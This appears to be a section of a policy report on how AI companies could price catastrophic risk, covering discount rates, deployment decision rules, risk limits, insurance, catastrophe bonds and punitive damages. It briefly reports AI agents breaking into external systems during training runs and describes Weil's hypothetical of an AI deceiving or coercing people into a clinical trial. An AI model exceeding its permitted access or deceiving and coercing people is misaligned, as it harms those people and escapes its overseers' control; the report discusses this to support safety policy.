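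"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" avoids relying on the value of future generations for two reasons. Many people don't think it would be a great loss if future people never existed. Counting future generations would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would reject them. An AI company's managers would probably be just as quick to dismiss an internal value based on trillions of unborn people. The value is very large even if it counts only the deaths of people alive today.

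### Discount rates and future people

The delay before a disaster matters because companies give later costs less weight than immediate ones. The present value of a loss L that occurs in n years, at a yearly discount rate r, is L ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ. Greenfield and Partnoy (2025), in *The Externality of Discounted Externalities*, point out that companies typically base r on their cost of capital, which gives a higher rate than society would choose. The table applies three of the paper's rates to the $1.42 billion from the worked case.

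| When the deaths would occur | 1% (social) | 7% (established company) | 30% (start-up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | $1.41 billion | $1.33 billion | $1.09 billion |
| In 10 years | $1.29 billion | $722 million | $10 million |
| In 100 years | $525 million | $1.6 million | less than one cent |

(Greenfield and Partnoy print $725,000 for a $10 million life at 30% after ten years, but the formula gives about $72,500.)

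The main example is Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. At $10 million per life, preventing those deaths would justify spending $3.1 billion on precautions ten years earlier at a 1% discount rate, but only about $1.7 billion at 7%. The gap remains even if the company expects to pay for every death in full, so it adds to the judgment-proof problem.

If misuse would follow within months of a release, the choice between a 1% and a 7% discount rate hardly matters. It matters much more when a company publishes a model's weights, because the company can't recall them and the harm might come decades later.

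The case for a high discount rate is that money invested at 7% doubles in about ten years and could then buy twice as much safety. This holds only if the company sets the money aside and the danger can still be averted later. A start-up's rate is high partly because the start-up may fail, but its failure would not make the victims' deaths less bad. A company valuing harm to outsiders should therefore use a rate close to the social rate. It should also let the VSL grow over time. The health department raises its figure by about 1.1% a year in line with expected earnings growth, so at a 3% discount rate the value of a future life falls by only about 1.9% a year.

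Over centuries, the discount rate largely determines whether future generations count at all. At 7%, a life lost in 100 years is worth about $16,000 today. At zero, which Greenfield and Partnoy consider philosophically defensible, it is worth the full $14.2 million, and a long enough future would outweigh everything else. Jones's version with one future generation is a compromise. He counts as many future people as there are people today and values each future life twice as much as a current one, since a newborn has more years left than an average adult. This triples the loss from extinction. A company could report one figure for people now alive and another that includes the next generation, so its board can see how much of the value depends on people who don't yet exist.

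### Consent, comparability and standing

Wage studies measure the extra pay workers accept for riskier jobs, but the people who would die in an AI disaster have not agreed to the risk and are not paid for it. People also tend to demand more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one, so a value based on willingness to pay probably favours whoever creates the risk.

The best reply is that no one can get individual consent from eight billion people, and that what people would pay for safety is at least evidence of what they want. Shulman and Thornley argue that policies guided by such evidence tend not to require much more of citizens than is in their own interests, and so can win democratic support. This argument is stronger for a government, which voters can remove, than for a company. The EPA says a policy passes a benefit-cost test if the people who gain could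 in principle compensate those who lose, whether or not they do, but after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate.

Another objection is that some losses have no equivalent in money, and that pricing the end of a civilisation misunderstands what it would mean. Greenfield and Partnoy answer that anyone who weighs a precaution against lives uses some value, even if only implicitly. Suppose that waiting costs $4 billion and prevents 100 expected deaths. A company that launches anyway has valued each death at less than $40 million. Leaving the value blank can also amount to setting it at zero. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on some health effects of ozone and fine particles because the estimates were uncertain. According to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), this effectively gave them no monetary value in the agency's analysis.

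This reply is weaker against a company that follows a rule than against one that ignores the deaths. A board that refuses to launch might also have refused at a cost of $40 billion, because it thinks nobody may impose such a risk. In that case, the $40 million figure fits its decision but doesn't explain it. A threshold expresses that view better than a price does. The company could apply a threshold to extinction and a price to smaller disasters, though it would still have to decide what probability to set as the threshold.

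Another question is who should choose the figure. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable harm to human life that require democratic deliberation. Practice in older industries supports this objection. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines.

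A company can reply that it has to decide on each release anyway until a government sets a limit for AI, and that an explicit value at least gives regulators something to correct. It can use an official VSL instead of inventing its own, but this removes only a small part of its discretion, because the company still chooses the probability of a disaster. Estimates of that probability can differ by a factor of ten or far more, while the health department's high VSL is about three times its low one.

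### What risk the public would accept

Economic theory gives little guidance on the largest acceptable risk. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) asks what one-time chance of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the answer is 33%. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster than that as people get richer, the answer falls to 2% or less. It could rise to about 25% if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, because a person who would otherwise die of cancer has less to lose.

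The public seems much more cautious. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe.

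The survey covers one country, and people may accept a hypothetical delay more readily than a real one. Its questions also concerned much larger risks than those in the release example, so it does not show what respondents would pay to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths. The closest evidence is that 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which Noetel says causes about 150 deaths a year. If that became the limit on expected deaths from the whole AI industry, a single release like the one in the example, with 100 expected deaths, would use two-thirds of the annual limit.

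## Turning the estimate into a price for a deployment decision

A company that has estimated how much risk a release adds and valued the possible loss still needs a rule for deciding whether to launch or wait. Many companies already use a similar rule for greenhouse gases. They set a price on each tonne they emit, whether or not a government taxes it, and include that cost when they decide what to build.

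### How internal carbon prices work

Suppose a factory needs a new boiler. An electric one would cost $400,000 more than a gas one over its life and would save 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At a shadow price of $30 a tonne, those tonnes add $300,000 to the gas boiler's cost in the company's spreadsheet, and gas still looks cheaper. At $50 a tonne they add $500,000, and the electric boiler looks cheaper. With an internal fee, a factory that chose gas would actually pay for those tonnes from its own budget, often into a central fund that pays for cutting emissions.

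In 2024, 1,753 companies told CDP, an organisation that collects environmental disclosures, that they used an internal carbon price, up from 927 in 2021. These counts appear in *Guidelines for setting a net zero-aligned internal carbon price* (2025), by Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero. Patch, a carbon-credit platform, and BCG, a consultancy, both have a commercial interest in the practice. Most of the companies do not charge anyone the price they set. Trellis' *How your company can set an internal carbon price* reports that almost two-thirds used a shadow price, and its *Microsoft, Autodesk and SwissRe among companies with highest internal carbon fees* reports that fewer than 600 charged a fee.

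Microsoft has charged its divisions a fee for their emissions since July 2012, and stresses that it collects the money rather than just calculating a "shadow fee". Trellis reported that Microsoft originally set the price by dividing the money it needed for environmental projects by its projected emissions, which gave $6–7 a tonne in 2014. A price set this way covers a budget but doesn't measure the damage a tonne does. If emissions doubled and the budget stayed the same, the price would halve.

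Microsoft's fee is now $100 a tonne for business travel and $15 for everything else. Travel accounted for about 202,000 of the company's 20 million tonnes of emissions in its 2025 fiscal year, according to its *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026), so the higher rate covers about 1% of the total. If the two rates applied to all reported emissions, the average fee would be about $16 a tonne. Governments charge an average of nearly $21, according to the World Bank (2026), and estimates of the damage from a tonne range from about $50 to $390.

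### Whether the prices change investment

Microsoft's emissions rose 25% in 2025, mainly because it built data centres and stopped buying some renewable energy certificates. In June 2026 it agreed to take power from a huge new gas-fired plant in Texas (Day, 2026, *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom*). The fee was plainly too small to stop an expansion that the company wanted for other reasons, though emissions might have risen faster without it.

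The broadest evidence comes from *Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance* (Lyu, Xin and colleagues, 2026), which compared listed companies that had adopted an internal carbon price with others that reported to CDP between 2014 and 2021. After adoption, American companies moved capital spending from their more profitable divisions to less profitable ones. Profitability fell slightly. Emissions grew more slowly over the next two years but did not fall overall. The shift in spending suggests that some companies act on the price, although less profitable divisions aren't necessarily cleaner.

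The level of the price had no additional effect on profits, possibly because companies set high prices where doing so costs them little. Lyu and colleagues found an average of about $118 a tonne in health care, compared with $32–42 in energy, basic materials, technology and utilities. An AI company could similarly announce a high price for a danger that its products hardly affect.

Smaller studies have mixed results on whether internal carbon pricing reduces emissions. Wang (2023), in *The Impact of Internal Carbon Pricing on Corporate Carbon Performance*, found that adopting a price did not necessarily reduce emissions, and that reductions came through higher capital spending. *Is internal carbon pricing an agent of change in the green transition?* (2026) found significant reductions among 57 companies. It gives the fall in total emissions as "2.677 times" the earlier level, which can't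 be literal because emissions can't fall by more than 100%. Companies choose whether to adopt a price, so those that do may have been planning to cut emissions anyway.

Shadow prices have the weaker record. Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero say shadow prices materially affected fewer than 5% of investment proposals at development finance institutions, which lend for projects in poorer countries. A company can also easily replace its shadow price with a more convenient one. New York's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of doing this with its carbon costs, but lost the case.

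### Where the comparison with carbon fails

An auditor can catch a factory that reports half its actual emissions by checking its fuel bills, but a company has no comparable way to check the probability of a catastrophe. If a product team claims that a release adds 0.1 percentage points of risk when the true figure is 0.3, a catastrophe is unlikely at either figure, so its absence wouldn't reveal the error.

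Even emissions measured in tonnes depend partly on accounting. Microsoft's reported emissions from its own operations and purchased energy rose from 402,600 tonnes to 2,878,315 in one year, partly because it stopped using certain energy certificates. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) acknowledges that these certificates did not bring new power to the grid. A division that paid by the tonne could have cut its bill by buying them. Outsiders can at least see what changed in this case, because the certificates and the electricity are both on record.

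Tonnes of carbon dioxide are also interchangeable, while a percentage point of risk may refer to a $1 billion fraud or the end of a civilisation. An AI company therefore has to say which incidents its price covers and how large they are on average. In the earlier example, the choice of tail changed that average about seventyfold, while estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon vary eightfold. No government charges a price for AI risk that a company could use as a benchmark.

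### The decision rule

Despite these problems, the arithmetic carries over. A company should release now if

ΔB > P × Δp

Here ΔB is the benefit that releasing now adds compared with waiting, Δp is the added chance of an incident in percentage points, and P is the price of one percentage point. P is 1% of the average loss per incident, so if incidents cost $50 billion on average, P is $500 million.

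Suppose a company can release a model today or spend 90 days improving its safeguards. The delay would cost $300 million in net benefit, which means everything that the company and everybody else would gain from the earlier release, less ordinary costs and before counting catastrophes. It would cut the chance of an incident of at least $1 billion by 0.3 percentage points. The break-even severity is the average loss at which the two sides are equal:

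$300 million ÷ 0.003 = $100 billion

The company only needs to know whether the average loss is above or below $100 billion. With the Pareto distribution and the $1,000 trillion cap used earlier, a tail exponent of 1 gives an average of about $15 billion. The delay then averts 0.003 × $15 billion, or $45 million, which is less than $300 million, so the company releases. If the exponent is 0.7, the average is $208 billion and the delay averts $624 million, so the company waits.

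The decision changes at an exponent of about 0.77, and the company cannot estimate the exponent that precisely, but it can still average the two cases. If it gives the fatter tail more than about 44% of the weight, the average exceeds $100 billion and it should wait. The estimate of how much the delay reduces risk matters less. At $208 billion, waiting is worthwhile if the reduction is at least 0.14 points, so staff could have overestimated the reduction by a factor of two without changing the answer.

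Suppose the company is worth $1.4 trillion and counts only losses it could pay itself. With an exponent of 0.7, this lower cap cuts the average loss from $208 billion to about $27 billion, as shown earlier. The delay then averts 0.003 × $27 billion, or $81 million, and the company again decides to release. Only the part of the loss that the company counts has changed, since the incident and its probability are the same.

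| Tail exponent | Average loss to society | Average loss the company could pay | Private price as a share of the social price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3.0 billion | $2.9 billion | 98% |
| 1 | $15 billion | $8.2 billion | 56% |
| 0.7 | $208 billion | $27 billion | 13% |

The gap between the private and the social price is small when the tail is thin and very large when it is fat. Even if courts made this company pay for every incident, liability would therefore give it nearly the right incentive against ordinary billion-dollar incidents but far too little against the incidents that make up most of the $208 billion. A board that refused to count any loss above about $90 trillion would also decide to release, although that cap is about 65 times what the company is worth.

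A company that considers only the full delay or none can miss a better option, which is a shorter delay. Suppose each 30 days costs $100 million, and the first 30 days cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points, the next 30 by 0.07 and the last 30 by 0.03. The break-even severities are then $50 billion, $143 billion and $333 billion. At a severity of $208 billion, the company should wait 60 days. At $75 billion, it should wait 30 days, though the full 90 days would fail the test. A product team that wants to launch can therefore offer the board only the longest delay, which the board is more likely to reject, and a safety team that wants more time can include weeks that barely reduce the risk. The board can prevent both by asking for the cost and risk reduction of each extra 30 days.

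### The price implied by a threshold

A company might prefer to set a limit on risk and avoid naming a price. But any limit that affects its decisions implies a price, because tightening the limit costs something. Let B(r) be the greatest benefit the company can get while accepting a risk of r, and let R be its limit. The company then solves this problem:

maximise B(r), subject to r ≤ R

If the limit binds, the company ends up at r = R, where

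B′(R) = μ

The Lagrange multiplier μ is the benefit per unit of risk that the company would gain by loosening the limit R slightly, or lose by tightening it slightly. Without the limit, a company that treated μ as the price of each unit of risk, and so maximised B(r) − μr, would choose the same r.

The earlier safeguards example shows how large the price can be. The risk of disaster started at 0.2%, and each $1 billion of safeguards halved it. Reducing the risk to a limit of R costs log₂(0.2%/R) billion dollars. Reducing it slightly further costs $1 billion ÷ (R × ln 2) per unit of probability, so R is exactly the right limit if the loss from a disaster equals that amount.

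| Limit on the risk | Spending needed | Cost of lowering the limit by another 0.001 points | Loss implied by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $14 million | $1.4 trillion |
| 0.05% | $2 billion | $29 million | $2.9 trillion |
| 0.025% | $3 billion | $58 million | $5.8 trillion |

A limit of 0.1% implies a loss of $1.4 trillion, which is what the company is worth. The company would choose almost the same risk if it ignored every dollar of harm it could not pay for. If the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the limit should be about 0.03%. If a model's risk is below the limit, the multiplier is zero, and the rule gives the company no reason to reduce the risk further, however cheap that would be.

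Carbon prices often come from targets in the same way. BCG charges its business units more than $300 a tonne if they miss their travel targets, because that is roughly what it costs to cut emissions with cleaner aviation fuel. Microsoft (2022) raised its travel fee to $100 to help pay for such fuel. These prices measure the cost of meeting a target, but not whether the target is right.

The same risk limit can also imply different prices for different products. Koessler and colleagues argue that using common units for different risks helps a company allocate safety resources consistently. But setting the same limit for every product can be inefficient, because in an efficient allocation the last dollar spent on each product reduces risk by the same amount. Suppose two models each start with a 0.2% risk of the same disaster, and each halving of the risk costs $0.5 billion for the first and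 $2 billion for the second. Reducing both to 0.1% costs $2.5 billion. Reducing the first to 0.04% and the second to 0.16% leaves the same total risk and costs about $1.8 billion.

### When a limit is better than a price

If a company knew all the costs and losses, it could use either a price or a limit on risk. In practice, it has to decide whether overspending on safeguards or accepting too much risk would be the worse mistake. Suppose it sets a price based on a $5 trillion loss and expects each halving of the risk to cost $1 billion, but the true cost is $4 billion. With the price, it spends about $2.7 billion on safeguards and accepts a risk of about 0.12%. With a limit of 0.03%, it spends about $11 billion. If the loss really is $5 trillion, the price gives the better result, because the extra safeguards cost more than the expected harm they prevent. If the loss is $50 trillion, the limit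 does better by about $35 billion.

A limit on risk is attractive when the company trusts its estimate of the loss much less than its estimate of the cost of safety, and when an error could be irreversible. It also suits harms that the board thinks nobody should be allowed to impose for profit. Koessler and colleagues add that once companies have found a risk, they have strong incentives to argue that it is acceptable. Setting a limit before the results come in makes this harder. Setting a price in advance does too, but it leaves more room for argument because a team can also inflate its estimate of the benefit.

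Many industries combine the two rules. They set an upper limit on risk that no activity may exceed, and below it they require the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company normally satisfies ALARP when the cost of further precautions would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefits. In effect, this is a price with a multiplier in favour of safety. At an average loss of $15 billion, the 90-day delay costs nearly seven times the harm it averts, so a company would wait if its multiplier were ten but release if it were three. Critics call ALARP vague, and the unspecified multiplier is a good example. An AI company could specify its multiplier in writing, along with the limit.

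### Counting benefits to outsiders

A company that counts harm to outsiders should count benefits to them as well, or it will delay releases that would do more good than harm. Revenue is a poor measure of those benefits. Suppose the $300 million in the example consists of:

- $200 million in extra profit for the company;
- plus $250 million in gains to customers beyond what they pay;
- minus $150 million in profit that rivals would have earned.

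A team that left out the last item would report a benefit of $450 million, and the break-even severity would rise from $100 billion to $150 billion. Using sales instead of profit would overstate the benefit further.

The effect of a delay is also easy to overstate, because a delay postpones some benefits without destroying them. Suppose another model would give outsiders $5 billion of benefits over one year of use. If its successor will replace it on a fixed date, a 90-day delay loses about a quarter of the year, or $1.2 billion. If the successor's date moves back too, outsiders still get the full year of use later, and the loss is about $36 million at a 3% yearly discount rate. A team can therefore make the delay look more than thirty times as expensive by assuming that the successor's date is fixed.

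Speculative benefits need the same treatment as speculative harms. If a company counts a small chance of an engineered pandemic, it should also count the chance that the model speeds up a cure for a disease. But a team might accept a rough guess about the cure while demanding proof of the pandemic risk, or a safety team might do the reverse. One safeguard is to have the same people estimate both, using the same time horizon and standard of evidence. Even then, the total may not show who bears the loss. Paying customers receive most of the $250 million, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model.

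### Rivals who would release anyway

If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, waiting prevents less harm. Let q be the share of the averted risk that would return through rivals. The delay then averts (1 − q) × 0.3 percentage points. If the average loss is $208 billion and the benefit is still $300 million, the company should release when q is above about 52%. A launch team could therefore justify release by persuading the board that slightly more than half of the averted risk would return through rivals.

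The second condition is the weak part of that argument, because a rival good enough to supply the danger can probably supply much of the benefit too. If q is 60%, the delay averts 0.12 points, worth about $250 million. If customers could also get 60% of their gains from the rival, the gains from releasing now fall from $250 million to $100 million, and the total benefit falls to $150 million. That is less than the value of the delay, so the company should wait after all. Even $150 million is probably too high, because more of the company's sales would come at the rival's expense. If rivals would replace the same share of the harm and of the total benefit, that share cancels out and their plans don't affect the decision.

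Rivals matter more when they are more careless than the company or would use their lead to do something worse. The company then has to estimate how its own launch would change their behaviour. An early launch might take customers from a reckless developer, or it might push that developer to launch sooner. A team can always imagine a sufficiently reckless rival, so the board should ask for a named company, an expected release date and evidence about its safeguards. The board can later check whether the rival released when the team predicted.

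Marginal-risk clauses would remain a problem even if companies forecast their rivals accurately, because each company treats the others' risk as given. In the earlier example of five companies, safeguards cost each company $0.5 billion and prevented $7.4 billion of harm if all five adopted them, but only $0.3 billion if one did. A price based on an equal share of the joint benefit would credit each company with about $1.5 billion, and all five would buy the safeguards. If only one company used that price, it would spend $0.5 billion to prevent $0.3 billion of harm. The equal-share price therefore works best as an offer conditional on the others accepting it, which a company can't arrange through its internal accounts alone.

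### Training and internal use

A price charged only at release doesn't cover earlier harm. In 2026, AI agents reached external systems during training and evaluation, before any customer had used the models. Koessler and colleagues count both starting a large training run and releasing a model among a developer's high-stakes decisions.

Suppose training a model adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, six months of internal use adds 0.2 and release adds 0.3. At $2.08 billion per percentage point, the charges are $208 million, $416 million and $624 million. Charging only for release would therefore leave out half of the total. It would also encourage the company to keep a dangerous model for internal use, and staff could still use that model to help build the next one.

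The order of the decisions also matters. Suppose the whole project is worth $1 billion, nearly all of it from the release. By the time the model is ready, the risks of training and internal use are in the past, so the company compares $1 billion with the remaining $624 million of risk and releases. At the start, it would have compared $1 billion with the full $1.25 billion of risk and not begun. The company therefore has to count the later stages when it approves the training run, unless it is prepared to stop before release.

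Staff can avoid a charge on training by dividing a large run into several experiments, each too small for review. They can avoid a charge on release by calling thousands of customers "testers". Charging for something the company can count, such as each run in which an agent has internet access, would make this harder. Anthropic's review found about one break-in per 47,000 such runs. At the earlier invented average of $1.1 million per break-in, the charge would be about $23 a run, and the total would rise with every unmonitored run. But a charge per run would encourage staff to do fewer, longer runs, which might be more dangerous. The $23 figure is also no more reliable than the guess about rare, very large losses behind it.

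### Charging the product team

An internal fee would charge this price to the product team. In the 90-day example, releasing today would cost the team $624 million at the higher severity and earn it $200 million in extra profit, so it would choose to wait without an order from the board. It would also look for cheaper ways to reduce the risk, such as a $100 million filter that removed 0.1 points and saved $208 million in fees.

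The same fee gives the team a strong reason to dispute the estimate. Lowering the estimated added risk from 0.3 points to 0.09 would cut the fee below $200 million and make the launch profitable. The people who estimate the probability should therefore not report to the team that pays. They shouldn't receive the money either, because a safety department that set the estimate and was funded by the fee would have a reason to exaggerate the risk.

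The team's profit also differs from the total benefit. If the expected harm were $250 million, releasing would be worthwhile for society, because the total benefit is $300 million. But the team would wait, because the $250 million fee would exceed its $200 million profit. The company could correct this by crediting the team with the $100 million net benefit to others. The team would then have a reason to overstate that benefit, and customers' gains are almost as hard to audit as the risk.

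Senior managers can undo the fee without changing any estimate. If they raise the team's budget by $624 million to cover it, or leave it out when they calculate bonuses, the team has no reason to change its plans. They can also weaken the fee by charging a lower rate for some risks. Klarna, a payments company, charges $200 a tonne for emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys, but only $10 for most emissions from suppliers and others outside its control. An AI company could similarly charge a low rate for misuse by customers because it doesn't control them. But misuse is one of the main ways a release could cause a catastrophe, so the company would be discounting one of the risks for which the full price matters most.

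## Comparing the internal value with insurance, bonds and liability

Managers can weaken an internal fee because everyone who sets it works for the company. Insurers and bond investors lose their own money if they misjudge the same risk, so their prices could be a useful check on the internal fee. But these outside prices reflect only part of the possible loss, and they include costs unrelated to harm.

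### What a premium contains

An insurance premium has three main parts. The expected loss is what the insurer will pay out on average. The capital charge is the return investors want on the money the insurer holds in case of a bad year. Expenses include staff and brokers' commissions.

Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of an incident that costs at least $1 billion, and buys liability insurance that pays up to $10 billion. With the Pareto distribution used earlier and a tail exponent of 1, the insurer pays $3.3 billion per incident on average, or $33 million a year. If it sets aside $2 billion for this policy and investors want an extra 8% a year on that money, the capital charge is $160 million. With $20 million of expenses:

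premium = $33 million + $160 million + $20 million = $213 million

The insurer can set aside less than the full $10 billion because its customers rarely all claim at once. AI weakens that assumption. Tomei and colleagues warn that many industries share the same underlying models, so one fault could cause failures in all of them. If the insurer had to hold the full $10 billion, the capital charge would be $800 million and the premium $853 million, even though the expected loss would be the same.

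The premium also barely rises when the tail is heavier. If the exponent is 0.7 instead of 1, expected harm to society rises from $148 million to about $2.1 billion a year, but the premium rises only from $213 million to $223 million, because the insurer never pays more than $10 billion. A company that used the premium as its internal value would overstate expected harm if the exponent were 1 and count only about a tenth of it if the exponent were 0.7.

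Liability insurance also pays only what the policyholder legally owes for the kinds of harm the policy covers. The insurer's expected loss, if estimated well, is therefore a lower bound on the expected harm. The premium may not be a lower bound, because it includes a capital charge that can push it above the expected harm.

Insurers can still change behaviour. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs to get better rates. An AI developer would respond the same way only if insurers could recognise good safeguards and sold enough cover for the discount to matter.

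### What insurers will cover

Anthropic made its IPO filing public in late October 2026. In the filing, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It called the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and said its own insurance might be insufficient.

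Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so this one is not an estimate of the risk. But *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already had a loss that its insurance did not fully cover, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's losses without limit. A company that gives one is acting as an insurer backed only by its own assets.

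Little is publicly known about the limits on AI developers' insurance policies. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is less than a third of the $1 billion property-damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, which would provide funds for victims but would not require an outside insurer to price the risk. In a 2024 interview, AXRP's *28*, the law professor Gabriel Weil said he understood that the largest liability policies stop at around $10 billion.

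Insurers have meanwhile been excluding AI from ordinary business policies. ISO, the organisation that writes standard American policy wording, published six exclusion forms in July 2025. A year later, according to Rosanes' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were already in force. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives 2,369 as the number filed for general liability policies alone. In Rosanes' account, which is more detailed and probably right, the records span several kinds of cover. Neither figure shows how many customers have lost cover, because one filing may apply to thousands of policies or to none.

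The broadest form excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. A builder who used AI for one cost estimate might have a later claim on the project excluded. Most of the affected policies belong to contractors and other small businesses that use AI, so the exclusions are little guide to what a developer would pay. But they remove a source of prices, because an insurer that excludes a risk doesn't have to quote a price for it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the insurer thinks the risk is high or can't judge it.

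Cyber insurance went through a similar stage before a separate market developed, and National Law Review expects AI to follow the same path. But Rosanes notes that separate cyber policies were already on sale when ISO addressed cyber risk in its standard wording. Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for contractors in the regulated market. Some specialist AI policies exist, but Bloomberg Law says some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. For a frontier model developer, those terms could exclude much of the danger.

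### A catastrophe bond for AI

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI, which would work as follows:

1. A developer, as the bond's sponsor, sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the entity keeps their money in safe assets as collateral.
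3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which plays the part of a premium.
4. If a defined event (the trigger) occurs, the entity releases some or all of the collateral to fund payouts, and the investors lose that money.
5. If the bond ends without a trigger, the investors get their money back.

With a bond, victims would not depend on an insurer's solvency, because the money is set aside from the start. But the bond can't pay more than its collateral, however large the disaster.

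The trigger is the hardest part to design. A court's award of damages would match the developer's liability well, but it could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above a set amount, would allow quick payment but might not match the harm. Investors call this mismatch basis risk, and Tomei and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike incident as an example. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but investors in a careful developer's bond could lose money because of a careless rival's accident. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it.

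The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year. Investors would want that amount plus four to six times as much again:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. According to AI Frontiers, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which is still less than the largest liability policies.

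Each developer's coupon would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. The saving would be small at first. If a developer with $100 million of cover improved enough to cut its coupon from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year, a thousandth of what the company in the release example would earn by launching early.

### Reading a probability from the coupon

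A company could compare the price of such a bond with its own estimate of the trigger's probability. If investors cared only about average returns, the spread (the part of the coupon above the return on safe assets) would equal the yearly probability of the trigger times the share of the collateral lost when it occurs. A 12% spread on a bond that loses all its collateral would then imply a 12% yearly chance of the trigger.

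Investors want more than that, and the extra is a risk premium. If m is the multiple of the expected loss that they demand on top of it:

spread = expected loss × (1 + m)

With m at 5, the 12% spread implies an expected loss of 2%. On a $500 million bond, the developer would pay $60 million a year, of which $10 million matches the expected loss and $50 million rewards investors for bearing the risk. Investors would want that reward because an AI disaster would probably also cause technology shares to fall, so they would lose money on the bond and on other investments at the same time. Hurricanes mostly don't have this effect. Investors also tend to charge more for risks that they find hard to model.

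Nobody can observe m directly. AI Frontiers puts it at roughly 2 to 5 for past catastrophe bonds and 4 to 6 for AI. A 12% spread could mean a probability anywhere from 1.7% to 4%. The probability is at most 12%, as long as investors understand the trigger and demand extra return for taking the risk.

The spread contains even less information about severity. Suppose the trigger is an incident that costs more than $10 billion, and its yearly probability is 2%. With the earlier cap of $1,000 trillion, the average loss once the trigger occurs is $30 billion for a tail exponent of 1.5, $125 billion for 1 and about $1 trillion for 0.7. Expected harm is therefore $0.6 billion, $2.5 billion or $21 billion a year. The bond would have the same price in all three cases, because investors lose $500 million whenever the trigger occurs, however large the harm.

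Two bonds with different triggers could help estimate the exponent. Suppose a second bond pays out only above $100 billion and has a spread of 2.4%, a fifth of the first bond's 12%. If m is the same for both, the larger event is a fifth as likely, which implies an exponent of 0.7. But if investors want a spread of six times the expected loss on the first bond and twelve times on the second, the larger event is only a tenth as likely and the exponent is 1. In the earlier example, the average loss per incident is $208 billion with an exponent of 0.7 and $15 billion with an exponent of 1.

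No set of bonds would price the risk of extinction, because an investor would lose everything whether she held the bond or government debt. She therefore has no reason to demand a higher coupon for that outcome. AI Frontiers argues that a bond's failure to sell would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume, but investors might also refuse to buy because they couldn't judge the risk at all.

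### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Courts can't collect damages after the worst disasters. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers for the risk of such disasters earlier, through punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller accidents. In his main example, a developer's AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. Some of the patients fall ill and sue. The system was plainly misaligned, and a model with the same flaw and broader aims might have done far worse. Weil would make the developer pay for that possibility as well as for the patients' injuries.

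The formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages is in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024):

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from outcomes too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would reduce the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable harms. EP is 1 if halving the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by 10%.

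Suppose the model carried a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction. Valuing 8.2 billion lives at $14.2 million each, as before, makes N $116 billion. If CT is $1 billion, the patients' injuries come to $10 million and EP equals EA, the patients receive 1% of N, or $1.16 billion, on top of their $10 million. If precautions against their injuries would have reduced the extinction risk half as much as the average precaution, the $1.16 billion falls to $580 million.

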